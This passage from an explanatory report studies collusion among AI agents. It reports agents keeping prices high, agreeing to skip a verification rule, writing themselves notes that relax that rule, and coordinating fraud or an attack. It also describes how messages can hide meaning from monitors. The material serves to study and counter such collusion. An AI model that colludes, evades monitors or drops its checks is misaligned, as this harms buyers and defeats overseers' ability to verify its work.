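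A third seller that sets prices at random might help more. Garra added one whose prices varied around the competitive price from before it joined, and the two AI sellers then charged less than the new competitive price. Some of this effect is ordinary competition for customers, and the method requires a real seller willing to set prices this way.

Prices also fell when the two sellers had different goals or information. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, the excess over the competitive price fell from 22% to 10% when one seller cared only about the current round, and to 7% when one couldn't see its rival's past prices. Theory predicts both effects. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, players need a patience of at least 1/2 to sustain cooperation. That minimum rises to 2/3 if they notice only half of all defections, and to 4/5 if they notice only a quarter.

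Using different language models did much less. A pair with models of different sizes still charged 21% above the competitive price, and the mixed pairs in *Institutional AI* divided the market about as much as pairs using the same model. So a market where every shop buys its agent from a different developer may be no more competitive than one where they all use the same agent.

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) analyzes theoretically what happens if one seller switches to a "no-regret" strategy. Over many rounds, such a strategy earns on average almost as much as charging the best single price throughout would have, given what rivals actually charged. The strategy models a person who sets prices by simple trial and error while the other sellers use AI agents.

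Suppose *N* sellers have no costs, the highest possible price is 1, and the cheapest seller makes the only sale each round. The least profitable seller then earns at most 1/*N* a round. If the sellers start in equilibrium, it can't gain by changing its strategy, so it still earns at most 1/*N* after switching. But by always charging some price *p*, it would make a sale whenever all its rivals charged more than *p*. Since a no-regret strategy does about as well as any fixed price, the rivals can all charge more than *p* in at most a fraction 1/(*Np*) of the rounds. Adding up these limits over all prices from 0 to 1 shows that the average market price can't be much higher than

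(1 + ln *N*)/*N*.

This limit is 85% of the highest price with two sellers, 52% with five, 33% with ten and 6% with 100. The same limit holds, up to a constant factor, if the seller that switches earns no more than the median. One such seller therefore lowers prices little in a small market, but several lower them much more. If *M* sellers switch, the average price is at most about *M*/*e*^(*M* − 1) times the highest price, whatever the other sellers do. That is 74% of the highest price when two switch and 9% when five do.

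The price can stay near its maximum if the most profitable seller is the one that switches, because the others may still be using threats to keep each other's prices high. It can also stay high if the AI sellers notice the switch and adapt to it. The second exception could matter a great deal for language models, which usually read the price history before every choice. Collina and colleagues proved their result for ideal players and did not test it on language models.

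### Training agents to wait for evidence

The remedies described so far don't change the models themselves. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model not to collude in the game where two agents check each other's work but can't send the complete log.

Rewarding correct verdicts would not have worked, because most of the work is correct. Suppose an agent scores 1 for a correct verdict, −1 for rejecting good work and −(1 + λ) for accepting bad work. If 87% of the work is good, accepting everything unseen scores higher than rejecting everything unseen unless the extra penalty λ is above about 11. If 95% is good, λ must be above 36, so the penalty has to grow as the agents get better at their tasks.

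Luo and colleagues instead made the reward for each verdict depend on the evidence behind it. The model lost a point for accepting work without the complete log, even if the work was right, and scored 0 for rejecting work without it. With the log, it gained a point for a correct verdict and lost one for a wrong verdict. It also earned a separate reward for solving its own tasks. Without this separate reward, its success rate after four rounds of training was 80.8%, compared with 86.7% with it.

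The model, Qwen3.6-27B, played 192 training games of six episodes each. On ten new task sequences, both agents accepted work without the log in 1% of episodes, down from 65% before training. Task success was 86.5%, compared with 87.0% before training. When paired with an untrained partner, the trained model accepted work without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts.

During these tests, agents were still told that they had been wrong to reject good work. After such feedback, the untrained model wrote itself a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time. It accepted work without the log in the next episode after 72% of those notes. The trained model wrote such notes 32% of the time and acted on 9% of them.

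After training, the agent still accepted the work 92% of the time when the complete log had arrived, the same as before. But when the log didn't fit, it rejected nearly everything, although 87% of the work was correct. So the training restores the check but also makes the agent reject much good work, and it would be better to let the log through. In Cahyono's experiments, making the rule possible to follow ended collusion, and so did wiping the agents' memories, but replacing one agent did not.

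The training also needs a program that can check whether the evidence arrived. This is easy for a log but much harder for, say, a claim about why a seller raised its price. The trained behavior persisted under a reworded rule and different message limits, but all the tests used the same game.

### Why reading the messages is not enough

Monitoring only messages would raise false alarms and miss real collusion. Two of Neves and Bussmann's sellers and many of Nakamura and colleagues' coalitions discussed colluding but didn't manage it. Fish and colleagues' sellers kept prices high with no way to message each other. Messages can also carry meaning hidden from outside readers.

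Results can mislead too, since sellers may reach the same high price without coordinating. So it helps to look at messages and results together.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs of agents are colluding, and a monitor that reads their messages flags 90% of the colluding pairs and 10% of the others. It flags 45 colluding pairs and 95 innocent ones, so most of its alarms are false. If a second check, on the agents' results, is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, about 40 colluding pairs and 10 innocent ones fail both. Flagging only the pairs that fail both checks cuts false alarms by nine tenths but misses about ten of the 50 colluding pairs, including many that never wrote anything suspicious.

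### Closing a channel or keeping it open

Closing a communication channel can prevent serious harm. In Ren and colleagues' study, fraudster agents found less than half as many victims once they could no longer share plans in private. But closing a channel does little to stop sellers that can coordinate by watching prices.

Preventing agents from exchanging messages can greatly reduce cooperation. Without messages, Madmoun and Lahlou's mixed groups never hunted stag, and the agents in Seyedin and colleagues' public goods game contributed about a third less often than with public messages. Agents on a shared project also need to talk to avoid doing the same job twice.

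Partly restricting communication can make things worse, as the message limit did in the game where agents check each other's work. Honest agents often need longer messages than colluders do, because proving that the work is sound takes a whole log, while agreeing to ignore the rule takes one word.

An open channel that outsiders also read could keep most of the benefits of communication. Agents in the public goods game contributed more often with public messages than with private ones, so making every message visible to the whole group need not reduce cooperation. But visibility within the group isn't enough, since the agents in the July incident planned their attack on a board they could all read. Somebody outside the group has to read the messages soon enough to act, and agents that expect this may move to another channel or write less openly. We can't tell from Agrawal and colleagues'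 auctions how well monitoring works on its own, because the oversight came with a message limit.

The best arrangement probably depends on which agents are talking. Agents on one team have good reasons to exchange plans and evidence, so their owner should usually give them a recorded channel with enough room to do so. Competing sellers have few good reasons to discuss future prices, and blocking that subject would prevent little useful communication. They may still need to discuss deliveries or technical standards, and those subjects are harder to separate from prices when the agents use ordinary language.

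### What competition law covers

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and also concerted practices, which need no formal agreement. Both generally allow a firm to watch its rivals' prices and adapt its own, so parallel prices, even high ones, are usually not enough on their own to prove a violation.

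A conversation between agents could supply the missing evidence. An agreement to fix prices can be illegal even if it fails, so the written deal between sellers in Neves and Bussmann's study could count against their owners even though it didn't keep prices high. The silent sellers in Fish and colleagues' market harmed buyers more but left no such record.

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be a defendant. The most obvious defendant is the company that deployed it, but it is unsettled how far a company is responsible for an agreement that nobody there asked for or knew about. Two European judgments from 2016 suggest how a court might reason. In *Eturas*, the administrator of a booking system sent the travel agencies using it a message announcing a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they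 distanced themselves from it. In *VM Remonts*, the court held that a company can be liable for an outside contractor's collusion if the company could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. A company that gives its pricing agent a private channel to competitors' agents might struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen collusion.

A software supplier can also be liable if it helps competitors coordinate. The developer of a general-purpose model that two shops happen to use is a less likely target, unless it knew about the scheme or designed the product for it.

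Recent American cases and laws have mostly dealt with software that competitors share. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. In November 2025, the Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement restricted the use of competitors' private data, especially recent data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* cites its result on unequal data as support for the government's theory in the RealPage case, but its experiment hid the rival's prices from only one of the two sellers.

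California went further with a law that took effect in January 2026. It bans using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others into adopting the algorithm's prices. It also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a case past the first stage. New York passed a narrower law in 2025 that bars landlords from using software to coordinate rents. These laws apply more clearly to a shared pricing service than to separate agents that learn to keep prices high by watching each other. It is unclear whether two shops that use the same language model, each with its own data and instructions, share an algorithm in the sense of the California law.

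Because the law depends so much on evidence of an agreement, companies have a reason to close message channels between competing agents. That would prevent openly negotiated cartels, but it could leave prices high and investigators without messages to use as evidence.
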